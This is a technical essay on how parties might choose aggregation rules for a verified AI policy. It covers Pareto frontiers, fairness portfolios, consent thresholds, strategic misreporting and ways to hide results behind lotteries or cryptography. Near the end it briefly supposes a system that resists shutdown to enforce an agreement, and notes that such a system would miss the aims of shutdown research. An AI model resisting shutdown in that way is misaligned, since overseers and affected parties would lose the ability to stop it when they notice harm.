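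There are too many policies to list. Even a process with 100 states and two actions in each has about 10³⁰ policies that always take the same action in the same state. The software instead gives each party's reward a weight and finds the policy with the largest weighted total, which is an ordinary single-objective problem. If all the weights are positive, that policy is on the Pareto frontier. Other weights can lead to other points on the frontier.

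Forejt, Kwiatkowska and Parker (2012), in *Pareto Curves for Probabilistic Model Checking*, worked out how to choose the weights and when to stop. One of their examples is a small process with two endings of interest. Suppose party A wants the first ending and party B wants the second. With all the weight on A, the best policy reaches A's ending with probability 0.4 and B's with probability 0.6. With all the weight on B, the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9, so no policy can give A more than 0.4 or B more than 0.9. The software then tries equal weights and calculates that the two probabilities can't add up to more than 1 under any policy. They add up to 1 under both known policies, so the frontier is the straight line between them and the search ends. On harder problems, the software keeps narrowing the gap between the points it has found and the limits it has proved until the gap is small enough.

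This frontier shows B that it would do better to argue about the disagreement point than about the rule. The utilitarian rule ranks every point on the line equally, and if both parties get 0 without an agreement, the Nash and maximin rules both choose (0.4, 0.6), the worst point for B. If B could get 0.5 without an agreement, the Nash rule would choose (0.25, 0.75) instead.

To reach that point, the parties would need a lottery in which they toss a fair coin once at the start and follow whichever policy it selects. If they rule out lotteries, the search by weights can miss good compromises. Suppose three policies give A and B (10, 1), (1, 10) and (5, 5). The Nash and maximin rules both choose (5, 5), but no choice of weights leads there, because one of the other two policies always has a higher weighted sum. Parties who saw only the results of a search by weights would conclude that one of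 them had to lose badly. Finding such points takes a slower method, which *Simple Strategies in Multi-Objective MDPs (Technical Report)* (2019) describes. The method often worked on models with over 100,000 states, though in one case it had found 65 points after two hours and was still searching.

Searching by weights also makes some results easier to foresee than others. Finding the utilitarian choice takes one run with equal weights. Finding the Nash and maximin choices takes more work because their weights aren't known in advance. A party with limited computing power may therefore know what it would get from the utilitarian rule well before it knows what the other rules would give it.

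### What a guarantee adds

Probabilistic model checkers are programs that prove statements about such processes. Two of the best known are PRISM and Storm. They can answer three kinds of question about several objectives at once:

- Is there a policy that gives A at least x and B at least y?
- What is the most A can get while B gets at least y?
- What does the whole frontier look like?

A learning algorithm can find a good policy but generally can't prove that no better one exists, whereas a model checker can, relative to its model and numerical precision. A party about to accept a disappointing result can therefore check whether any policy would have given it more without hurting the others. A model checker can also compute the most A can get while B gets at least y. If y is what B would get without an agreement, this maximum is A's aspiration, which the Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining rule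 needs.

These calculations are feasible for models with up to hundreds of thousands of states. In *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024), which compared several programs, Storm took 1.26 seconds to find the best long-run average for a single objective in a model with 284,446 states, on a computer with 8 gigabytes of memory. Additional objectives make the problem harder. Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues showed in *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2008) that the time needed to approximate the frontier grows only polynomially with the size of the model. An exact frontier can have a number of faces that grows exponentially with the size of the model and the number of objectives, but the method of Forejt and colleagues usually needed few steps in practice and was up to 150 times faster than earlier ones.

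The number of parties is a tighter limit. According to *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification*, PRISM can draw frontiers for two objectives and its extension MultiGain for three, while Storm has no stated limit. PRISM and Storm can both check whether a particular division among more parties is possible, but the programs returned conflicting results for some of these checks.

The number of states grows much faster than the system. Twenty yes-or-no facts produce more than a million states. A health programme with 2,100 participants, each either engaged or not, has 2²¹⁰⁰ states, a number with 633 digits. For problems of this size, researchers give up the proof and rely on learning or rules of thumb.

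In *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Li and Cao (2026) consider it impractical to find the whole frontier of a large problem, so they look only for policies that are best under some set of weights. They train one neural network that takes the weights as an input, so a user can enter new weights and get a policy without retraining. To make the policies fair, they score each one by sorting the parties' utilities from lowest to highest and giving the most weight to the lowest. This score becomes the utilitarian rule if the weights are equal and maximin if all the weight is on the lowest utility.

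Siddique and colleagues also show that a policy can be fairer if it depends on what each party has received so far as well as on the present state, because it can then compensate a party for earlier losses.

### A short list that covers every p

A frontier with thousands of points is hard to discuss in a meeting, and Kim and colleagues point out that it doesn't show which point to choose. They propose reducing it to a portfolio, a small set of policies that comes close to the best result under any rule in the p-mean family. This family runs from maximin at p = −∞ through Nash at 0 to the utilitarian rule at 1.

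To build a portfolio, one picks a target α, such as 0.9. For every p from −∞ to 1, the portfolio must contain a policy whose p-mean is at least α times the highest possible. The algorithm starts close to the maximin end, where p is very negative, and finds the best policy there. It then searches for a higher p up to which this policy still meets the target. It finds the best policy at that p and repeats the search until it reaches p = 1.

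The search is quick because a policy's p-mean never falls as p rises. If its score at one value of p is already at least α times the best score at some higher value, it must meet the target everywhere in between. The number of policies needed depends on α and on κ, the ratio of the largest possible reward to the smallest, but not on the number of parties. Its upper bound grows in proportion to

ln κ / ln(1/α).

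With κ = 100 and α = 0.9, the proof allows for about 90 policies, but the portfolios in the experiments never had more than ten.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on three problems. In the first, a taxi on a six-by-six grid serves four routes of varying difficulty, and each route counts as a party. In the second, an aid agency divides supplies after a disaster among 12 groups of neighborhoods that differ in income, population density and distance from important infrastructure. The researchers generated 10,000 candidate policies for this problem.

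The third problem uses real data from ARMMAN, an Indian organization that sends weekly voice messages about health to mothers. Health workers can also phone a limited number of these women each week, and the policy determines whom they call. The researchers sampled 2,100 women, simulated 12 weeks, and counted a woman as engaged if she listened to a message for more than 30 seconds. An exact solution is intractable at this size, so they used a standard rule of thumb that ranks the women by how much a call would help. They prepared 200 candidate policies, each for a different set of priorities, such as favoring older or poorer women. A tool built on a language model turned these priorities into reward functions.

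The table shows each portfolio's score at the value of p where it did worst, as a share of the best score any candidate policy achieved.

| Policies in the portfolio | Disaster aid | Health calls | Taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.706 | 0.924 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.904 | 0.982 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.937 | 0.982 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 0.982 | – |
| 5 | 1.000 | 0.994 | – |
| 6 | – | 0.999 | – |
| 7 | – | 1.000 | – |
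| 8 | – | – | 0.87 |
| 10 | – | – | 0.99 |

In the health problem, one well-chosen policy reaches at least 0.924 of the best score for every p, and seven policies reach 1.000 after rounding. Policies picked at random averaged 0.479 for one policy and 0.667 for seven. Finding the seven well-chosen policies meant solving 69 optimization problems, but a version of the method that solved only seven reached 0.990. The taxi results go up and down because the learning algorithm is partly random and does not always find the best policy.

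These results suggest that a committee may not need to resolve its dispute about rules. If a single policy is within 8% of the best for every p, the committee could adopt it without agreeing on whether p should be 1, 0 or −∞, since the group would lose little whichever value is right.

The scores also depend on whether the software averages each party's rewards over many runs and then applies the rule, or applies the rule to each run and then averages the scores. Suppose one policy tosses a coin and gives two parties either (10, 0) or (0, 10), while another always gives them (4, 4). The toss averages (5, 5), so maximin ranks it higher under the first method. Under the second, maximin ranks (4, 4) higher, because one party gets nothing after every toss and the toss therefore scores 0. Kim and colleagues used the first method for disaster aid and health calls and the second for the taxi. They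 note that the second is better when the result of a single run matters most, and many public policies run only once.

### What a small loss can hide

Suppose that 13 groups must choose between two policies. Policy X gives 12 of the groups 10 each and the last group 20. Policy Y gives every group 10.1. The average is 10.8 under X and 10.1 under Y, so Y reaches 94% of the best average. Y does even better at lower values of p and is the best policy at the maximin end. With a target of 0.92, the portfolio algorithm would start with Y, find that it met the target for every p, and stop. The portfolio would then leave out X, which would give the last group about twice as much as Y.

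The more groups there are, the less a change for one of them affects the score. With 100 groups, a similar change would lower the average by less than 1%. The maximin rule doesn't prevent this loss, because it protects the worst-off group and the group that loses was the best off. If utilities are comparable and need is equal, a defender of the portfolio may be right that a group getting twice as much as everyone else has a weak claim to keep its advantage. But the group may get 20 because it is sicker and benefits more from treatment, and the score would not show this.

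Publishing each group's results separately would give health workers a better basis for choosing a policy. Kim and colleagues do this for a portfolio of three health policies built with a target of 0.60. They chart the total reward for each age and education bracket, with 1.0 representing a baseline policy trained only to keep women engaged, and the three policies affect the brackets differently. If each bracket had a representative, these charts would also give it a reason to prefer one policy over the others, which would revive the dispute that the overall score had made look small.

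The charts cover only the short-listed policies and the groups that someone chose to plot. A policy might leave every age bracket's total unchanged while moving calls from poorer women to richer ones within each bracket. To learn what it has lost, a group would need to find the best policy available to it, as party A can with a model checker, rather than only compare those on the short list. A group that expects the target to keep its favorite policy off the short list should argue for a higher target.

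### Picking the rule by its consistency

A group could choose a rule by testing candidate rules on the votes, instead of asking the parties which result they want. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (Berker, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) proposes dividing the voters at random into two halves, applying each candidate rule to each half separately, and measuring how much the two results differ. After many random divisions, the method picks the rule whose results differ least on average. The idea comes partly from peer review. When two panels of reviewers judged the same papers for the NeurIPS machine learning conference, they disagreed about more than half of the accepted papers, and many people took this as a sign that the process was arbitrary.

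In one example, a third of the voters rank three options in the order a, b, c, a third a, c, b, and a third b, c, a. The candidate rules are plurality and veto (also called anti-plurality). Counting a tie as half a disagreement, the two halves of the voters disagree on an average of at most about 1.31 of the three pairs of options under plurality and at least about 1.5 under veto, so the method picks plurality.

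Berker and colleagues argue that choosing rules in this way can stop a powerful actor, such as an incumbent running for re-election, from changing the rules for its own benefit. This works if the group commits to the method before anyone knows the rankings. Once people know the rankings, they can run the same calculation. In the example, plurality puts *a* first and veto leaves a three-way tie, so the voters who rank *a* last know that they lost the tie because of the method. At that point the method is another aggregation rule, and people can rank it by its results like any other.

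The method can also take scores instead of rankings and choose between, for example, arithmetic and geometric means, so it could in principle settle a dispute between the utilitarian and Nash rules. But a party might foresee which rule the method would pick. Suppose that nine parties would get 6 from policy X and 5 from policy Y, while a tenth would get 1 from X and 4 from Y. For the whole group, the utilitarian rule selects X and the maximin rule selects Y. When the group splits in two, maximin always selects Y in the half with the tenth party and X in the other half, so the halves disagree in nearly every division. The utilitarian rule selects X in both halves about three-quarters of the time. Because the utilitarian rule is more consistent, the method would pick it, and the tenth party should oppose using the method.

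This will often happen when one party is much worse off than the others. That party can be in only one half, so a rule that depends on it will look unreliable. Consistency is a reasonable test when the voters are a sample from a larger population and a different sample would have served as well. It makes less sense when each party is there because the decision affects that party in particular. The method also needs a fair number of parties, since with only three, a quarter of the random divisions put everyone on the same side.

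Berker and colleagues prove that moving an option up in some voters' rankings can change which rule the method picks, and the new rule may rank that option lower. A party could therefore hurt its favorite policy by supporting it more strongly. They also prove that any rule-picking method that treats voters equally and handles reversed rankings symmetrically has this problem for some sets of candidate rules. But if every candidate rule elects the option that beats all others head to head whenever one exists, any method of picking among them will elect it too. When there is such an option, the parties can foresee the winner and nobody gains by arguing over the rule.

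### Agreeing on what to rule out

Parties who cannot agree on the best policy might still agree on which ones are unacceptable. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) study how to combine individual consent into collective consent. Each person reports a utility for every option and which options they find acceptable. The output is a set of options that society consents to, which may be empty or include every option. People choose from this set at a later stage.

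Dong and colleagues give three reasons to exclude an option. Too few people may accept it, it may harm a minority disproportionately, or a clearly better option may be available. The simplest test for the first is to require that some fixed share of people accept the option. They prove that such tests are the only ones that treat all people equally and all options equally, judge each option independently of the others, and never exclude an option because more people accept it.

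Parties that can foresee results can easily exploit a threshold. Suppose three parties each have a different favorite policy, and a policy needs acceptance from two of them to pass. If each party honestly accepts its top two policies, all three policies may pass, as in the earlier three-party case. If one party accepts only its favorite, its second choice drops out, which helps that party if it expects its second choice to win at the later stage. If all three parties do this, no policy passes.

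To protect minorities, Dong and colleagues let a group block an option if all its members find it unacceptable and agree that enough other options are better. A group with a third of the votes must agree that more than two-thirds of all the options are better. With only three policies, one party out of three can't block even its worst, because at most two of the three, exactly two-thirds, can be better. Nobody can block a policy in the three-party case, so the whole dispute moves to the later stage.

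Adding one policy can reverse this. With four policies, each party prefers three to its worst, so it can block its worst. If the new policy is everyone's third choice and every party finds its last choice unacceptable, all three original policies are blocked and only the new one is left. With the payoffs from the three-party case, a policy worth 5, 4 and 3.8 would have this effect, though none of the utilitarian, Nash and maximin rules would choose it. Whoever can add options to the list therefore has a lot of power over the result. Dong and colleagues also propose a version in which options are harder to block the more people accept them, which should make this outcome less likely.

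For every option that a minority blocks, the method identifies the group responsible, so a party can't anonymously block a popular policy to improve its own position. This may discourage the tactic among parties who will have to deal with one another again.

How much uncertainty remains depends on when the parties settle the rule for the final choice. If they give consent before anyone has decided how to choose among the surviving policies, they may know what every policy would give them but not which policy will be chosen. That uncertainty gives each party some reason to report honestly which policies it could accept. If the parties already know that the final choice will follow the utilitarian rule, each can calculate which policies it needs to block.

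*Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026) requires everyone's approval. Stakeholders in an AI system differ in how much risk they accept, and each has a minimum standard. The software proposes lotteries over the possible ways to deploy the system, and each stakeholder answers only yes or no. It then finds a lottery that everyone accepts, or proves that none exists, with as few questions as possible. This suits parties who don't want to reveal their utilities or can't put numbers on them, and nobody needs to agree on a utility scale or an aggregation rule. But there may be many acceptable lotteries, and the order of the questions affects which one the software finds first. A party that expects a better proposal to follow can also reject a lottery that meets its minimum standard, and its answer will look the same as a sincere no.

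## What remains uncertain after verification, and ways to hide the results

A payoff table from a verified world model can look exact even though many of its inputs are uncertain. Most of this uncertainty does not make it easier to agree on an aggregation rule, because the parties can still tell which rule favors them.

### Ranges instead of payoffs

In the 2022 design with the bargaining solver, davidad treated the world model as a large class of models and expected a checker to bound how well a policy performs across the class. A party would then see a range of payoffs for each policy instead of a single one.

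In the three-party case, the utilitarian rule gives parties 1, 2 and 3 payoffs of 12, 2 and 4, the Nash rule gives 6, 7 and 3.5, and the maximin rule gives 4, 5 and 6. Suppose each party knows each of its payoffs only to within ±w. It can then be sure which of two rules it prefers only if its payoffs under them differ by more than 2w. The table shows the value of w at which each preference becomes uncertain.

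| Comparison | Party 1 | Party 2 | Party 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian and Nash | 3 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Utilitarian and maximin | 4 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Nash and maximin | 1 | 1 | 1.25 |

Once w reaches 0.25, party 3 is unsure whether it prefers the utilitarian rule to Nash. Party 2 stays certain it prefers maximin to the utilitarian rule until w reaches 1.5, when its payoff under the utilitarian rule could be anything from 0.5 to 3.5. When w is between 0.25 and 1, party 3's doubt affects only one of the three majorities in the cycle. If party 3 decided in favor of Nash, Nash would win every pairwise vote, but party 1 would still know it was losing.

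Even these figures overstate the uncertainty. A party that takes the middle of each range as its best estimate ranks the rules as before. So does a party that looks only at the bottom of each range, because all the ranges have the same width. Errors also tend to affect several policies at once. A dry year would hurt North under every reservoir plan, so North might be unsure what plan A is worth but certain that it is worth 6 more than plan B. Software can compare two policies within each model in the class, which may give a much tighter bound on the difference between their payoffs than on either payoff.

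A cautious party can change its mind about which rule it prefers if it knows its payoff more precisely under one rule than under another. If party 3 knew its utilitarian payoff to within 0.2 and its maximin payoff only to within 3, it could count on at least 3.8 under the utilitarian rule and 3 under maximin, and might choose the utilitarian rule. That would make agreement easier, but only because party 3 compared its own guaranteed minimums.

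Errors can also change which policies the rules select. If the parties choose a rule now and apply it to better figures later, the utilitarian choice could change from P1 to P2 once w reaches 0.25, but only if all six errors favor P2. If the errors are independent and equally likely to take any value in the range, the utilitarian rule still selects P1 about 85% of the time when w is 1.

An approximate frontier has the same effect as a small w. Anyone who pays for more computing can get a closer approximation, so this uncertainty may remain only for the parties with the least money.

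### Utilities that parties report

The software has to learn what each party wants, often from its choices between pairs of options. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, point out that people may be unable to compare two options. If they have to choose anyway, they may choose differently the next time, and will look irrational to the software. A town that cannot weigh jobs against wetlands may have no preference between two plans, and so none between the rules that lead to them. Who benefits from each rule then remains uncertain until the town makes up its mind.

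Benavoli and colleagues also show that, in their model, a person has no incentive to lie to an assistant whose only goal is to serve that person. Several parties sharing one system do have such an incentive. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, notes that a party might exaggerate what it could get without an agreement, or misreport its beliefs to make the system's decisions seem more important to it. In the three-party case, small lies are enough:

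- Under the utilitarian rule, party 2 can multiply all its figures by 1.4. The sums become 18.8, 19.3 and 17, so the rule selects P2, party 2's favorite.
- Under the Nash rule, party 3 can claim that it would get 1.25 without an agreement. The products of gains become 66, 94.5 and 95, so the rule selects P3, party 3's favorite.
- Under the maximin rule, party 2 can report a payoff of 3.4 from P3 instead of 5. The smallest payoffs become 2, 3.5 and 3.4, so the rule selects P2.

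If every party can lie, none knows for certain what any rule will select. But each can still guess which lies it could get away with. For example, a party that can convince others it has a good alternative to agreement will favor the Nash rule. Choosing a rule then means choosing which lies will help most, and the parties have no more reason to agree on that than on the results themselves.

### Later decisions and absent people

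Buchanan relied on rules that govern many decisions nobody can foresee. A verified policy can cover decades, but it already specifies what the system will do in each state of the model. A party's expected payoff from the policy therefore includes the later decisions, weighted by their probability, so the party can rank the rules even if it doesn't know which states will occur.

More uncertainty remains if the rule will also choose the policies that come afterwards. davidad suggested limiting the main policy to some number of decades, so there could be successors. George Mason similarly argued at the US Constitutional Convention that even selfish delegates should protect the poor, because within a few years the descendants of the rich would be spread throughout the lowest classes. According to Vermeule (2001), in *Veil of Ignorance Rules in Constitutional Law*, delegates from large and small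 states still often pursued their short-term interests. Vermeule says this can be rational because people care less about the distant future, and because if they can predict only the short-term effects, they may as well decide by those.

The three-party case shows how much the first reason matters. Suppose party 2 knows it will keep its role for five years, during which maximin would give it 3 more a year than the utilitarian rule. After that, it has an equal chance of each role every year, so it expects the utilitarian rule to give it 1 more a year than maximin. If party 2 values all years equally, the later gains make up for the early loss after another 15 years. If it values each year 5% less than the one before, this takes another 41 years, and at 6% the gains never make up for the loss.

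People with no delegate at the negotiations, such as future generations, may face the greatest uncertainty. That does not make the delegates less sure of their own payoffs. Their absence can make agreement easier, but only by removing a possible objection. If party 3 had no delegate, P2 would be better than P3 for both remaining parties, and the Nash and maximin rules would both select P2, the worst policy for party 3.

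### Agreeing because everyone expects to win

Parties with different forecasts may agree on a rule without any of them doubting that it will benefit. Critch studied two players who build a machine to act for both of them but disagree about how the world works. Critch proved that a policy that is efficient by both players' own estimates must judge how well each action serves a player by that player's own beliefs. It must also shift priority over time to the player whose beliefs better predict what the machine observes. At each step, the machine maximizes

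a₁ × P₁(o) × E₁[U₁] + a₂ × P₂(o) × E₂[U₂],

where a₁ and a₂ are the weights that the players agreed on at the start, Pᵢ(o) is the probability that player i's beliefs gave to the machine's observations so far, and Eᵢ[Uᵢ] is the utility that player i's beliefs now predict for player i.

In Critch's example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob, who each get 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. The robot's sensors will show the cake as either red or green. Alice is 90% sure it will look red, and Bob is 90% sure it will look green. If they start with equal weights and the cake looks red, Alice ends up with nine times Bob's weight and gets the whole cake. If it looks green, Bob gets it. Each expects 27, compared with 20 from sharing. A robot with fixed weights cannot offer them this, because it would give one person the whole cake rather than half only if that person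 had at least two-thirds of the weight, and Alice and Bob cannot both have that much.

Critch describes such a machine as settling a bet. Each player expects to gain by their own estimate, but whatever the true chance of red, one gets 30 and the other gets nothing, which is 10 less in total than if they had shared the cake. An observer who thought both colors equally likely would expect each player to get only 15.

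When a wide range of models remains possible, parties can make similar bets on rules. If w is 3, party 2 may believe that the utilitarian rule will give it 5, Nash 4 and maximin 2, while party 3 may believe that the same rules will give it 7, 0.5 and 3. All three parties would then vote for the utilitarian rule. Parties 2 and 3 agree because each expects to do well, and they might stop agreeing if they compared their evidence. Behind a veil of ignorance, by contrast, each party takes seriously the chance that it will lose.

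Critch assumes that the players know one another's beliefs and have already learned what they can from them. Without this assumption, one player's eagerness to bet should make the other wary. Alice might even give up some of her weight to learn what Bob knows. If the players share the same beliefs, the weights never shift, so parties who truly accept a single world model cannot make such a bet. Parties who have accepted only a class of models still can, because each may privately favor a different model in the class.

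### Choosing the rule before running the calculation

The remaining uncertainty hides little about the results, so the parties might try to create more. The simplest way is to settle the rule before anyone calculates the results. Vermeule finds the same idea in the constitutional ban on retroactive criminal laws, since legislators who write a law in advance cannot know who will break it. In 1886 Senator Sherman recommended a bill on counting electoral votes because it came at the start of an administration, when neither political party could gain from the decision.

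A party can defeat this remedy by running its own model, even a fairly inaccurate one. Party 2 only has to tell a payoff of 2 from a payoff of 5, which it can do with errors of almost 1.5 on each. Keeping the data from the parties would also be hard. *Designing Redistricting Institutions* (Cox 2006) considers barring legislators from consulting voter data when they draw electoral districts, and calls the idea "fairly fanciful" because election returns, party registrations and census figures are public. Much of the data for a world model would be public too.

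The parties also have to vote before the results arrive, and some may prefer to wait. In *Voting behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Ginzburg (2024) models two factions that must both approve a project. Each would pay a cost, but only one would benefit, and news of which one could arrive at any time. If the news arrives before they approve the project, the loser blocks it forever. If the benefit is 1 and each faction's cost is 0.3, both support the project only while each has at least a 30% chance of benefiting.

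Suppose that faction A has a 60% chance of benefiting, that news can arrive early only if A is the winner, and that both factions are patient. The longer they hear nothing, the less likely it is that A will benefit. Faction B therefore waits until A's chance has fallen to 30% and A is about to withdraw its support. There is a 43% chance that news arrives first and ends the project. Waiting raises B's expected payoff from 0.10 to 0.23 but lowers A's from 0.30 to zero. Ginzburg finds that committees in this kind of situation tend to wait too long, and that a deadline often helps. A worse project can have a better chance of approval. If the project's cost were 0.4 instead of 0.3, A would withdraw sooner, and the chance of approval would rise from 57% to 67%.

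A vote on aggregation rules would need a similar deadline, set before the software runs. A party that hopes to use the results to avoid a bad rule has reason to ask for more time.

### Delaying the effects

The parties could also let everyone see the results but delay the policy until a time when their positions are harder to predict. Vermeule reads the Twenty-Seventh Amendment to the US Constitution this way. A change in congressional pay takes effect only after the next election of representatives, so members who vote for a raise may no longer be in office to receive it. In *Legislative sunrises*, Fagan and Levmore give the example of an agreement to create new federal judgeships after the next presidential election, made when nobody yet knows which party will fill them.

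Cox proposes delaying new electoral districts for two or three elections. This might work better than requiring the districts to last, because a party could draw lasting districts to win the first election and then rely on incumbency in later ones. An AI policy that takes effect immediately could similarly strengthen its early winners before the parties' positions had time to change.

The delay needed depends on how quickly roles change. In the three-party case, suppose there is a 10% chance each year that the parties' roles are redrawn. By the earlier thresholds for foresight, the policy would have to be delayed 11 years for the utilitarian rule to win every pairwise vote, and 23 years for all three parties to favor it. If the yearly chance were 50%, delays of two and four years would be enough.

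A party with its own model could also forecast its future role, so better forecasting makes the necessary delay longer. A 23-year delay could outlast the danger the policy was meant to address, and the model used to verify the policy would be 23 years old when it took effect. Cox recognizes a similar problem with outdated census figures and suggests using population projections, but the parties would also learn more about their future positions from those projections.

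Losers could cancel the agreement during the delay. Cox notes that opponents who returned to power could repeal a districting plan before it took effect. *Promoting Consensus in Society Through Deferred-Implementation Agreements* (Porat and Yadlin, 2005) argues that the rich might accept redistribution that starts later, because by then they might be poor. Porat and Yadlin think such agreements are rare mainly because the parties fear that future generations will not carry them out.

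### Lotteries and taking turns

Drawing lots is the most direct way to make results unpredictable. Vermeule notes that American law uses it to choose juries and award radio spectrum, but constitutional law hardly uses it. Following the philosopher Jon Elster, he suggests that people who value reason dislike admitting that it cannot settle a question.

If a lottery chose the policy, the parties wouldn't know which policy would win, but they would still know the odds. With equal chances for P1, P2 and P3, the three parties' expected payoffs would be about 7.3, 4.7 and 4.5. Parties 2 and 3 would both do better under maximin, so a majority would choose it over the lottery. The parties would also start arguing about what the odds should be.

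A lottery over roles creates a veil of ignorance. If each party has an equal chance of each role, no party can foresee which rule will favor it, so parties with the same attitude to risk should agree on a rule. A private model gives no party an advantage as long as nobody can predict the draw. But a lottery only works if the parties can swap roles. Companies could draw lots for priority on a shared computer, but North and South cannot trade places.

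Taking turns has the same limit, and agreements to take turns can also break down. Suppose the parties adopt the utilitarian rule and each fills each role once over three rounds, expecting 18 in total. Before the last round, one party is due to take the role that pays 12, and the other two are due to take the roles that pay 2 and 4. Those two would get 5 and 6 under maximin, so they have a majority for changing the rule. The party due to get 12 can foresee this, so it has less reason to accept the low payoffs in the earlier rounds.

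### Keeping the figures private

The software could also choose a policy without showing anyone the table, by using secure multiparty computation, which lets people calculate a result from figures they keep private from one another. To find the sum for P1, each party splits its payoff into two random-looking numbers and gives one to each of two helpers. Party 1 might split 12 into 57 and 55, which add up to 12 because the arithmetic starts again from zero at 100. Each helper adds up the numbers it receives, and the two totals combine in the same way to give 18. Neither helper learns any party's payoff unless the two share their numbers with each other.

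*NDAI Agreements* (2025) proposes giving this job to AI agents that run inside secure hardware. It starts from the risk that a buyer who sees an inventor's idea will use it without paying. Each side gives its agent private information, the agents negotiate inside the hardware, and nobody learns more than the final outputs reveal.

Under these methods, each party still knows its own payoffs but not the others'. Party 1 knows that the three policies would give it 12, 6 and 4. If it thinks each of the others' payoffs is equally likely to be anywhere from 2 to 7, it can calculate that the utilitarian rule has at least a 98% chance of selecting P1, compared with about 38% for maximin. If party 3 expects the others' payoffs to be anywhere from 2 to 12, it gives the utilitarian rule only about an even chance of selecting its favorite policy. So secrecy does little to hide the utilitarian result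 from the party with the most at stake, and that party's enthusiasm for the rule may alert the others.

Once the parties know the chosen policy, each can use its own model to predict what it will get. They could keep the policy secret with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2026) uses such proofs to show that a secret system meets a public specification. The owner first publishes a commitment, which hides the system but prevents anyone from swapping it for another. The owner also publishes a certificate that assigns a number to each state. The number can never rise, and it must fall whenever the system takes certain undesirable steps, so those steps cannot go on forever. The proof then shows that the hidden system meets these conditions.

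Within two hours, the prototype could handle systems with about 4,000 states, or about two million if they had a suitable mathematical form. *Certified but Private* (2026) is about zero-knowledge proofs of guarantees for neural networks. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme is funding Berrang, Giacobbe and Yang Zhang to work on verifying AI safety while preserving privacy.

With such tools, the parties could approve a policy that they knew to be safe without knowing whom it favored. But Berrang and colleagues warn that the public specification and certificate may reveal information about the secret system, and in the extreme case identify it completely, a problem they leave open. Secrecy would also make it harder for each party to protect itself. Party 2 could insist on a payoff of at least 3 only by writing this into the public specification, which would reveal that the policy was not P1. The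 system's actions would also gradually reveal the secret.

*Rational Secret Sharing and Multiparty Computation* points out that nobody can force a party to join such a calculation, so joining has to be in the party's interest. A party with a good private estimate of the result may refuse.

### When the losers find out

However the parties hide the results, the losers will eventually learn that they lost. Ginzburg cites a 1991 model by Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik in which everyone may support a reform while its effects are uncertain, but voters may reverse it once they know who has lost. The parties could likewise reverse a policy they chose behind a veil. If they keep the final vote on deployment in davidad's design, they could reject the policy before it starts.

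Losers could also demand a new rule by threatening to stop the policy. Suppose any party can do this, and everyone then gets 0 unless they reach a new agreement. Under the utilitarian rule, party 2 gets 2 and would get 5 from maximin, so it gains by stopping the policy if it thinks it has more than a 40% chance of getting maximin instead. Under maximin, party 1 gets 4 and would get 12 from the utilitarian rule, so it gains if it thinks its chance of getting that rule is more than a third.

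The parties could prevent this by requiring everyone's consent to stop the system, but then a party that noticed real harm could not stop it alone. According to Benavoli and colleagues, shutdown research aims for a system that shuts down when someone presses the button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise does its job well. A system that resisted shutdown to hold losers to their agreement would not meet this aim.

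A compromise would let any party pause the system, but the system could restart only under the existing rule unless every party agreed to change it. Party 2 could still keep the system paused until the others agreed to the change it wanted, and it would have a strong incentive to present its objection as a safety concern.
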